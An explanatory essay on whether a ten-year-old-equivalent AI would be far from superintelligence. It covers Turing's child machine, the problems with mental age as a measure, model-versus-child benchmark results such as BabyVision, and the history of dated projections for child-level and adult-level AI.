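# How far a ten-year-old-equivalent AI would be from superintelligence, and how timelines to human-level AI are forecast

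## The idea of a machine that grows up, and the claim about superintelligence

Developmental AI starts with little knowledge and gains its abilities through experience, as a child does. Some forecasters give one date by which such a system will match a ten-year-old and a later date by which it will match an adult. Some people infer that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, must come later still, probably by a long way. This inference draws on the old idea of a machine that grows up. It also depends on newer terms (AGI, takeoff, timelines) that writers use in different ways.

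### Turing's child machine

The idea of a machine that grows up comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) proposed a test in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and then asked how to program a machine to do well at it. He estimated that writing the whole program by hand would take sixty workers fifty years, so he looked for a faster method by considering what shapes an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested programming only a child's mind and then educating it.

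The idea appealed to Turing because it would leave less to program. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so a programmer could write something like it fairly easily. Much of the work would then pass to the teacher, and Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

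Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and teach the next. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to arise by chance.

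Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. Engineers now call this reinforcement learning. Turing noted that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry, so learning a poem by heart would be slow and painful. The machine would therefore also need a way to receive ordinary instruction in some language. It would not need legs, or perhaps even eyes. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

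Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical properties into AI as it develops, connects that remark with a central difficulty of modern neural networks, which is that engineers can guide the training but only partly understand what forms inside the network.

Turing had tried the idea on one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He did not decide whether it was better to start with an abstract activity such as chess, or to give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both.

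### Developmental AI and language models

Roboticists took up the sense organs and the naming from Turing's passage. Their field, developmental robotics, got its name in 2001, and *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) traces it directly to that passage. They build robots that work out their own abilities, using principles that psychologists have observed in children. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that gathers its own data by exploring, keeps old skills while it adds new ones, and learns from the people around it, all within a single developmental history. This involves more than showing a robot easy examples before hard ones.

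In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) use the broader name "developmental AI" for AIs with bodies that start with some innate competences and learn more by interacting with the world, including people. In one of their examples of what such a system would have to manage, a toddler sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of packages, leaves his blocks and opens the door. The boy has to understand that his father has a plan and needs a free hand to carry it out, and that the packages will fall if nobody helps. In the April 2024 version of the paper, Stefik and Price judged that no developmental AI had surpassed a child younger than a toddler.

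A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is made differently. Engineers collect human writing, adjust a neural network until it predicts the next word well, and then train it further with rewards for good answers. The writing usually amounts to trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). An English-speaking child takes in roughly 100 million words by about age 12, an estimate used as the basis for the training text in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). One trillion words is ten thousand times as many.

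Children and AI models differ in how they get their data as well as in how much they learn from. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, invite researchers to a yearly contest in training language models on at most 100 million words. A typical entry still learns from a fixed set of text that it had no part in collecting. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, focus more on who chooses what to learn from and how. A child decides what to attend to, and switches between watching, trying things out and listening to instructions. Engineers make those decisions for an AI model in advance, and after deployment it learns "essentially nothing". (It can use what it reads during a conversation, but the network itself doesn't change.) Dupoux and his co-authors propose what they call a blueprint for a machine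 that would direct its own learning.

A developmental AI is supposed to pass through stages, so when people describe it by an age, one can at least ask which stage it has reached. The makers of a language model aim for adult performance from the start, with no childhood stage, and the model may draft a decent contract without any of a toddler's experience with blocks and doors.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

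The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had grown too narrow. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) cites IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and did nothing but play chess, as the sort of project they had in mind. AGI here means AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *Broad Timelines* (2026), uses the concrete task of learning on the job as easily as a human does, in any white-collar work. In an insurance office, such a system would learn to handle claims about as fast as a capable new employee, and if it were moved to a newspaper, it would learn that job instead.

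Other definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities worth 10% each. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

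The choice of definition matters for the term "ten-year-old-equivalent AGI". A ten-year-old can learn most of what adults do but cannot do it yet. A machine at that level might count as AGI under a definition that includes learning, but it would fail both the well-educated-adult standard and OpenAI's. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the notion of general intelligence. She told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension, since young children learn fast and flexibly but their quickly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

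Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Today's chess programs easily beat any human player, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, contract law, military planning and almost everything else that people do with their minds.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how long this takes. The most relevant task is AI research, because an AI that can do it can help build its own successor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Hendrycks and colleagues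 point out that AI able to run the whole research cycle by itself could arrive before or after AGI, so people who discuss takeoff do not all measure it from the same starting point.

None of these boundaries is sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above. Hikers planning a route can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud or above it, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it.

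### What a timeline forecast is

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a defined event could happen, with a share for "never" if needed. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. An 80% range usually runs from the date when that probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since the event cannot happen earlier than now but could easily come decades later than expected. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who in early 2026 was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some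 time after 2050.

Several newspapers overstated how far Kokotajlo's forecast had slipped because they compared his old most likely year with newer figures of another kind. He and his colleagues published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was his most likely year and that his median had already moved to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) compares like with like, and shows that his median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. That is a real delay, but a smaller one than counting from 2027 would suggest. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. That is a different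 event from the one in Ord's example, so the gap between the two dates does not measure a change in the forecast.

### The argument

With those terms in place, the inference from ten-year-olds to superintelligence comes to this:

1. A developmental AI will reach the level of a ten-year-old by some year.
2. Its rate of development so far shows when it will reach the level of an adult.
3. Superintelligence lies well beyond the adult level.
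4. The further distance will take a long time to cross.

Therefore an AGI equivalent to a ten-year-old would be far from superintelligence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developmental AI starts from nothing in 2030 and matches a ten-year-old in 2035. It has covered ten years of childhood in five, so by premise 2 it would continue at the same pace and match an eighteen-year-old in 2039. That pace can't be used to predict a date for superintelligence, because no human age corresponds to it, and mental age, a concept from intelligence testing, doesn't help at that level. The argument therefore also needs premises 3 and 4.

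The particular year in premise 1 matters less than one might expect, since the conclusion is about an interval. Write $T_{10}$, $T_A$ and $T_S$ for the dates at which AI reaches the ten-year-old level, the adult level and superintelligence. Then

$$T_S - T_{10} = (T_A - T_{10}) + (T_S - T_A).$$

The first bracket is the rest of the growing up, and premise 2 supplies it. The second bracket is the takeoff, and premise 4 makes it long. Push all three dates back by a decade and the interval stays the same. (Each date is really a probability distribution, so subtracting one median from another does not, in general, give the median length of the interval.)

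The word "far" in the conclusion can refer to ability, meaning that a superintelligence could do a great deal that the childlike machine could not, or it can refer to years. Premise 3 is about ability and premise 4 is about years, and speed connects the two.

How long an AI takes to reach superintelligence depends on how fast it improves as well as how far it has to go. Suppose superintelligence is 100 points above an adult on some scale. (The score from Hendrycks and colleagues won't work here because it stops at 100% for a well-educated adult.) An AI that starts at adult level and gains 5 points a year takes twenty years to get there. If it gains 5 points in the first year and its yearly gain then doubles every year, it has gained 75 points after four years and reaches superintelligence during the fifth. A gap of only 10 points also takes twenty years to close at half a point a year. So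 a person can accept premise 3 and reject premise 4, or can think superintelligence is only slightly above adult ability and still expect it to take a long time.

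## What "equivalent to a ten-year-old" can mean

Premise 1 of the argument assigns a mental age to a machine. Psychologists began assigning mental ages to people more than a century ago, and the practice ran into trouble within about twenty years.

### Mental age and its critics

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his student Théodore Simon published their first intelligence test in 1905, as Crump (2021) recounts in *Intelligence Testing*. They wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. In a later version, they sorted the tasks by age, assigning a task to age eight if most eight-year-olds could do it and most younger children could not. A child who completed the tasks up to the ten-year-old level had a mental age of ten, regardless of the child's real age.

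A mental age of ten is good news about a seven-year-old and bad news about a fifteen-year-old. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Later testers multiplied the result by 100 and called it the intelligence quotient, or IQ:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mental age}}{\text{actual age}}$$

If IQ is mental age divided by actual age, times 100, an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125, and a twelve-year-old with the same mental age has an IQ of 83. This ratio is useless for a machine, because a language model that scores like a ten-year-old six months after its training ended would have an IQ of 2,000, which would fall to 1,000 six months later without any change in the model.

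In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure. One of his objections was that testers were using two definitions, perhaps without noticing. A child's mental age can be the age for which the child's score is average, or the average age of everyone who gets that score. The two definitions give different numbers because scores vary a good deal among children of the same age.

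Suppose a tester examines children between five and fifteen, whose average age is ten, and finds that scores rise with age along a straight line, with a correlation of 0.8. Take the score that is average for eight-year-olds. By the usual definition, a child with this score has a mental age of eight. But the children who get it include weak ten-year-olds as well as bright six-year-olds, and their average age comes to

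$$10 + 0.8^2 \times (8 - 10) = 8.72.$$

So the same child counts as either eight or nearly nine. The higher figure also depends on which children the tester examined, and a sample with fewer older children would lower it.

Mental age is even harder to apply to adults. Average scores on the tests of the time stopped rising somewhere between the mid-teens and twenty, so a group of forty-year-olds did no better than a group of sixteen-year-olds. A score at that level is average for every age from sixteen to forty and therefore corresponds to all those mental ages at once. Testers dealt with this by declaring sixteen or eighteen to be the adult level. With a ceiling of sixteen, Stern's ratio gives an ordinary forty-year-old an IQ of 40, unless the tester also counts the person's actual age as sixteen. Thurstone recalled how the journalist Walter Lippmann had ridiculed the claim that the average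 adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. The average adult's score defines the adult level, so the claim could only mean that somebody had set the norms badly.

Mental age, as usually defined, stops at the adult average because no age group averages higher, so the scale ends well below the level of an expert and far below that of a superintelligence.

Thurstone wanted to replace mental ages with percentiles. An eight-year-old might score higher than 70% of eight-year-olds and 50% of ten-year-olds, and percentiles also work for adults. He still accepted saying that a particular eight-year-old is as bright as the average ten-year-old. That statement compares scores, and we can make the same comparison for a machine if we name the test.

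### How much ability grows between five and twenty

How much of an adult's ability a ten-year-old already has depends on the ability. Some memory tests have a natural unit, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them. A five-year-old typically manages about four, a ten-year-old about six and an adult about seven, so roughly two thirds of the growth after age five is over by ten. Speed at simple tasks and skill at unfamiliar puzzles improve through childhood and peak in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades.

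Most tests have no unit as natural as the digit, so the amount of growth they measure depends on which items the tester includes. Suppose the average five-year-old knows 10 of the words on a vocabulary test, the average ten-year-old 30, and the average twenty-year-old 50. The gain from five to ten is 20 words, the same as the gain from ten to twenty. If the tester adds 20 legal and scientific terms that twenty-year-olds know and ten-year-olds don't, the later gain doubles to 40 words, even though nobody's vocabulary has changed.

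Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* tries to deal with this for questions with right and wrong answers. He used the spread of ability among children of one age as the unit of measurement, and placed neighbouring ages on a common scale by comparing how many children in each group passed the same questions. A statement such as "ten-year-olds are on average half a unit above nine-year-olds" then depends less on which questions are used. But the unit still comes from differences between children, and may not suit a machine whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike any child's.

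### Three claims about a machine

People who call a machine equivalent to a ten-year-old may mean that it performs as well as the child, that it learns as well as the child, or that it is going through the same learning process and has reached the stage of a ten-year-old. These claims lead to very different expectations for the machine's progress over the following year.

Equality in performance means that the machine currently scores the same as a ten-year-old on a given set of tasks. An adult who has studied Portuguese for a year may speak it about as well as a five-year-old in Lisbon, but nobody expects the adult's Portuguese to develop as the child's will. If the developers don't change the machine's network, it will score the same next year. If they train a new one, its score will depend on what they changed and how much they spent.

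A machine that equals a ten-year-old in learning ability can learn new skills from as little experience as a ten-year-old needs. It might now be able to do almost nothing, or it might already have mastered the content of a law degree. What it can do next year depends on how much experience it gets. From one child's year of lessons and play it should gain about what a child gains, but its owners could give it far more experience than that, or none. Alison Gopnik's remark that young children learn fast and flexibly suggests that younger learners are better for some purposes, so a ten-year-old's learning ability is not simply a weaker version of an adult's.

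The strongest claim is that the machine learns by the same process as a child and is now at an earlier stage of it. We have reason to expect an eleven-year-old's abilities after another year of growing up (or six months, for the imaginary machine that covers childhood at double speed) only if this claim is true. Premise 2 of the argument depends on it. But human scores level off around the end of the teens, so a machine that followed the human course would reach the adult level and then slow down or stop, still far from superintelligence. To show that a machine is following that course, its makers would need matching scores at several ages, not just one, with skills arriving in a similar order and similar mistakes along the way.

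### An adult's test, applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5

The most thorough attempt to put language models through a human-style battery of tests is the one behind the well-educated-adult definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues took its ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of statistical work on test results. The map sorts ability into broad areas and then into narrower skills. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) got these scores, out of 10 for each area:

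| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Full marks in mathematics require calculus and probability as well as arithmetic. The questions on storing memories involve much more ordinary tasks, such as summarizing the ending of a novel draft the model saw yesterday or naming a person it met the day before. Both models scored zero on all of these questions. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and identifying which flat pattern can't be folded into a cube, and on finding a path to the centre of a maze.

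A ten-year-old's marks would presumably be almost the reverse of GPT-5's. The child would lose most of the points for calculus and many for general knowledge, but gain points for remembering yesterday's story and finding the way through the maze. Their totals might even be close, though a parent or an engineer would learn very little about either the child or GPT-5 from them.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They also acknowledge that weighting the ten areas equally is one choice among many. Developers, they note, use a model's strengths to cover its weaknesses. For instance, they give a model that can't retain anything between sessions a huge amount of text at the start of each one. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on jobs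 that build up material over days or weeks.

Those scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the project website maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official total for the much stronger models of late 2026. At least one of GPT-5's gaps has probably closed. It scored zero at working out unstated rules from feedback alone, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the newer model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

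That result bears on equality in learning ability, but it covers only part of what a ten-year-old does. A child who works out a new game on Monday is still better at it on Friday, whereas a model can work out a game in one session and start from scratch in the next, unless someone has saved its notes or trained it again. The model's skill at learning games quickly also depends on earlier training with thousands of times more words than any child hears. Anyone making a fair comparison of learning ability therefore has to say whether that training counts as part of the model's experience.

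### Models and children on the same questions

Few researchers have given children and AI models the same test. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) did so in *BabyVision*, using 388 picture questions that need hardly any language or knowledge. To write them, they consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. One question shows three curling lines leading from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and asks which item goes in which bin. Others ask for the matching shadow, the way through a maze, or the number of blocks in a pile where some blocks hide others.

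Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks, while no model scored above 20.5% on that task.

For the children, Chen and colleagues cut the test to 20 questions that fit into one 45-minute class. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took it. Most leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro consistently scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the typical six-year-old, so by the usual definition its mental age on this test was between three and six. The same model scored 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions that include pictures and cover 30 disciplines.

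The comparison with children is small. On a 20-question test, a difference of 20 percentage points is only four questions, and all the children came from a single school population. But the gap between the models and the adults on the full test is far too large to blame on a few unlucky questions, and the models' written reasoning helps to explain it. Chen and colleagues found that the models tried to turn the pictures into words. On the bins question, where a person would simply follow the line, Gemini 3 Pro described it as going left, curving down and running along the bottom, and switched to a different line at a crossing.

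Models soon scored higher. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published new BabyVision scores when it announced its model Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. These scores are close to the adults' 94.1%.

The July models could write and run Python programs as they worked, so their scores aren't directly comparable with January's. A program can enlarge a corner of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel, and no child in the study had such a tool. But Python probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Kimi's reported scores on several other visual tests differ by at most 23 points with and without Python, while the best BabyVision score rose by about 41. Those tests differ from BabyVision, so this is only a rough check.

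Between January and July, the best score rose from somewhere between a three-year-old's and a six-year-old's to nearly an adult's, while a child would have matured by only half a year. The January score was not a stage of childhood that a model then grew out of, because the July score came from a different model that another company had trained and given a tool. The order in which the models gained skills is also evidence against the idea that they learn as children do, since they could answer college questions before they could reliably follow a line across a page.

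Developmental AIs are the systems that might fit the strongest claim, but there are none at the ten-year-old level to examine. As of 2024, Stefik and Price knew of none that had progressed beyond the level of a toddler.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the clock face

The unevenness grew during 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain calculations are, which had been unproven since the late 1970s.

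Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* chapter reports that, earlier in the same year, the best model on a test of reading clocks with hands was right 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. It also reports that models scored between 60 and 90% on professional work in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. The top model on the clock test was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has replaced several times since, so the clock result may well be out of date, like the BabyVision result.

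Newer models are uneven too, though the weak spots are no longer so childish. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether models can interpret scientific images, with 161 tasks and three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra got all three attempts right on 101 tasks, or 63%, and the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, managed only two more. Models often went wrong even after inspecting an image at length. (A percentage on one test isn't comparable with a percentage on another, and many adults would do badly on these images. The scores do show that a model which has nearly exhausted one very hard test can have plenty left to learn on another.)

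No single age fits such a profile. Giving each skill its own age and taking the average wouldn't work, because the model's mathematical ability has no equivalent age. The scale ends at the level of the average adult, who can't prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of help. Leaving mathematics out of the average would omit the most important thing about the model. GPT-5's abilities were also uneven in a way that human experts' normally aren't. Many mathematicians can't cook, but never being able to remember a conversation from the day before, as was the case for GPT-5, would be a medical problem in a person.

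### What an age is still good for

Comparing an AI to a child of a certain age conveys many abilities at once, more quickly than a table of ten scores would. A family told that a household robot is like a ten-year-old will guess that it can go to the corner shop for milk, notice that the shop has closed early, try the one across the road, and remember next week which of them stays open late. They will also guess that they shouldn't leave it alone with a baby for the weekend. Such guesses mostly work for people because abilities tend to rise together through childhood, so a child who can do one of these things can usually do the others.

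There is some evidence that abilities rise together in machines too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that many abilities of AI systems improve with the amount of computation used to train them. The research group Epoch AI relies on a similar pattern when it combines many benchmarks into a single index. So a defender of age equivalence can reasonably reply that every summary loses detail, and that one number is often enough to tell a weak system from a strong one.

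An overall index can still put two strong systems in the wrong order for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Using the correlations to defend an age has another problem. They show that a model that beats another at one thing tends to beat it at others, but all the models could improve together and still be far better at calculus than at reading clocks. The family's guesses about the robot depend on its having roughly a child's mix of strengths and weaknesses.

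If a developmental AI began with a body and senses, and learned to follow a line with its eyes before it learned to read, "like a ten-year-old" could fairly describe what it can do, and perhaps roughly indicate what it would learn next. Evidence for this would have to come from tests at several stages, on skills that its makers had not singled out for training. The description would no longer apply once the AI passed the average adult at most things, because there would be no older age group to compare it with.

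## Dated projections of child-level and adult-level AI

No developmental AI has reached the level of a ten-year-old, so the only way to judge a date for that level is by how similar projections have turned out. There are fewer of these than one might expect, and most are about toddlers. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, a page about a proposed British research programme, argues that modelling a child of two to five may be a crucial intermediate stage, because such a child can already talk, handle objects and ask for help.

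### Turing's sixty workers

Turing's estimate of sixty workers for fifty years was for a program with an adult's abilities, written entirely by hand. Turing got it by dividing the size of the program by the speed of the programmers. He thought that a machine could play his imitation game well with no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that speed for fifty years would produce

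$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ digits.}$$

This gives the sixty workers no days off, and Turing added that nothing could go into the wastepaper basket.

Turing gave no date for the child machine, but he expected the end of the century to be the time to try his test. By then storage was no obstacle, since an ordinary home computer's hard drive held many times a billion binary digits (125 megabytes). But no program could yet pass for a person in a serious conversation. Turing had estimated how long it would take to write the program down without allowing any time to work out what to write.

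### Cog, aged six months to three years

In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) at MIT proposed a robot called Cog that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to take on increasingly abstract tasks. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms.

Cog's target age depended on who was describing it. A member of the team wrote in *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995) that they wanted at least the intelligence of a six-month-old. A New Scientist article, which a blogger reposted as *Building A Robot With Human Intelligence* (2013), gave the target as a two-year-old, and a PC Magazine item quoted on the website OpenQNX made it a three-year-old. None of them named a year by which Cog would get there. Rodney Brooks, who led the project, had an informal measure of success, according to MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?*: his students should feel bad about switching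 Cog off. (People can feel that way about a toy dog.)

By about 2000, Cog could follow things with its eyes, reach for objects and play with a Slinky, as Control Engineering's *MIT's Bouncing Baby Robot?* describes. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* reports that Cog never managed the purposeful social behaviour of its sister robot Kismet, which took turns babbling with visitors. In 2005, twelve years after the Cog project began, The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* listed a toddler's ability to recognize objects among Brooks's career goals. He said no robot really understood the objects it came across outside the lab.

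Brooks was much more cautious about adult-level abilities. In 1998 he told MIT News that a human-like robot such as the one in Star Trek "probably won't happen in my lifetime".

### A roadmap with ages and no years

The most careful attempt to define the stages is *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which came out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. The paper arranges seven test scenarios along the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood, which run from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. In one scenario, a robot or a virtual character attends preschool. In others, a machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum or learns video games that its developers have never seen.

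One scenario is based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's doubt that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the test, the robot knocks, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues judged that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice. If the robot also gets about a week, the test measures learning as well as performance.

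The roadmap has no dates. Adams and colleagues also declined to set an order for acquiring skills, because researchers were pursuing the same skills in very different orders. Roboticists tended to start with seeing and moving, while people working with formal logic started with language and inference. That decision looks wise now that language models have answered college questions before they could reliably follow a line across a page. But without an order, passing one test gives little idea of when a machine will pass the next.

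As a rough measure of progress, they did suggest that a system could fairly be called almost there if it did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 90% of the skill areas. But the last 10% could take longer than the rest. Those last areas might include long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

### Goertzel's toddler

Ben Goertzel, who helped write the roadmap and leads the AGI software project OpenCog, has been much more willing to name years. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a conference three years later he said he had seven years left, repeating his earlier caveat that it was ten years "if we really tried".

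Goertzel (2010) estimated on his blog that building an "AGI toddler", as a robot or a character in a virtual world, and then teaching and studying it would cost $25 million over five years. The annual budget was $5 million, of which $4.3 million would pay 33 people about $130,000 each and the rest would cover computers and an office. He itemized the budget but assumed the five-year timeline. "My bet is we can get an AGI toddler by that time," he wrote, adding that it might take three years, or seven or eight.

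Goertzel estimated that, with full funding from the start, toddler-level AI would arrive around 2015, or by 2018 at the slowest. He told a reader that getting from there to an AGI scientist of Nobel-prize standard might not take much longer. OpenCog's website at one time listed full human-level AGI as a milestone for 2019 to 2021. None of these projections came true on time, and in 2024 Stefik and Price still knew of no developmental AI beyond the toddler level.

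OpenCog did at least plan a proper test, using the vocabulary part of the WPPSI, a standard intelligence test for preschool children. This evaluation is the first milestone in *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, a timeline that starts in May 2013. Psychologists know how children of each age score on the test, so a result would have given the robot a mental age for vocabulary.

In July 2020 Goertzel thought human-level AGI was five to twenty years away, with superhuman AGI less than three years after that. He said his own company could "fairly likely" reach the human level in five to seven years, or by the summer of 2027, with reasonable funding, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). In March 2024 a blogger at The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, doubted Goertzel's then-current estimate of three to eight years and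 guessed twenty to thirty. Goertzel has since given TechRadar an estimate of three to five years.

Goertzel was dating different things (a singularity, a toddler-level AI, a human-level system) under different conditions, so his projections aren't a single forecast that keeps slipping. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from large language models, which OpenCog wasn't building, and that is a bigger problem for his method than the different dates. His method could still be wrong even if human-level AGI arrives in 2029, about when he projected.

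### Voss's schedule and Sutskever's student

Peter Voss runs a twelve-person company that is trying to teach an AI in roughly the order that children develop, starting from age three. In *The Secret is Out*, he reports that the system has reached "roughly 3 and 4-year-old language and reasoning ability" and is moving on to the five-year-old level. He expects it to reach adult level within 18 to 24 months if he can add about 50 people. He wrote this about a year after his company returned to pure AGI work in late 2024, so his forecast would put adult-level AI between mid-2027 and early 2028 if the new staff had started immediately.

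Voss's team spent less than ten person-years on getting to age four, or at most about two and a half per year of childhood, excluding work on the commercial software they started from. Sixty-two people working for 18 to 24 months would supply 93 to 124 person-years for the fourteen years from age four to eighteen, or seven to nine per year of childhood. The plan therefore leaves room for each later year to take about three times as much work as an early one, but not for a year that needs a new idea. Voss says he sees no fundamental problems, only engineering ones that more people can solve.

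Voss's team checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests. This is the right kind of evidence, but Voss gives no scores, and a team that writes both the lessons and some of the tests can easily end up teaching to those tests.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, uses age differently. In November 2025 he told Patel to imagine that he produced "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know very little, and would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The age describes how much the machine knows, while "superintelligent" describes how well it learns, so on this view a machine could be superintelligent before it has an adult's knowledge.

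Patel asked when there would be a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, which means 2030 to 2045. He gave no calculation, and he had said earlier in the conversation that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made a similar guess of 5 to 25 years.

### Where the years came from

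| Projection | Source of the date | Could outsiders test the level? | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, hand-written adult program | Program size and writing speed | Yes, with the imitation game | None |
| Cog, infant to three-year-old | No date | Barely, as the age kept changing | Adult level perhaps not in Brooks's lifetime |
| Adams and colleagues, preschool to adult | No dates | Yes, for most scenarios | No order or dates |
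| Goertzel, toddler | A bet, with a budget built on it | Partly, once OpenCog chose a preschool test | Expected to follow quickly |
| Voss, adult | A staffing plan | Yes, if he published scores | Adult level 18 to 24 months after hiring |
| Sutskever, human-like learner | A guess | Not without a definition of learning "as well as a human" | Superhuman ability follows from the learning |

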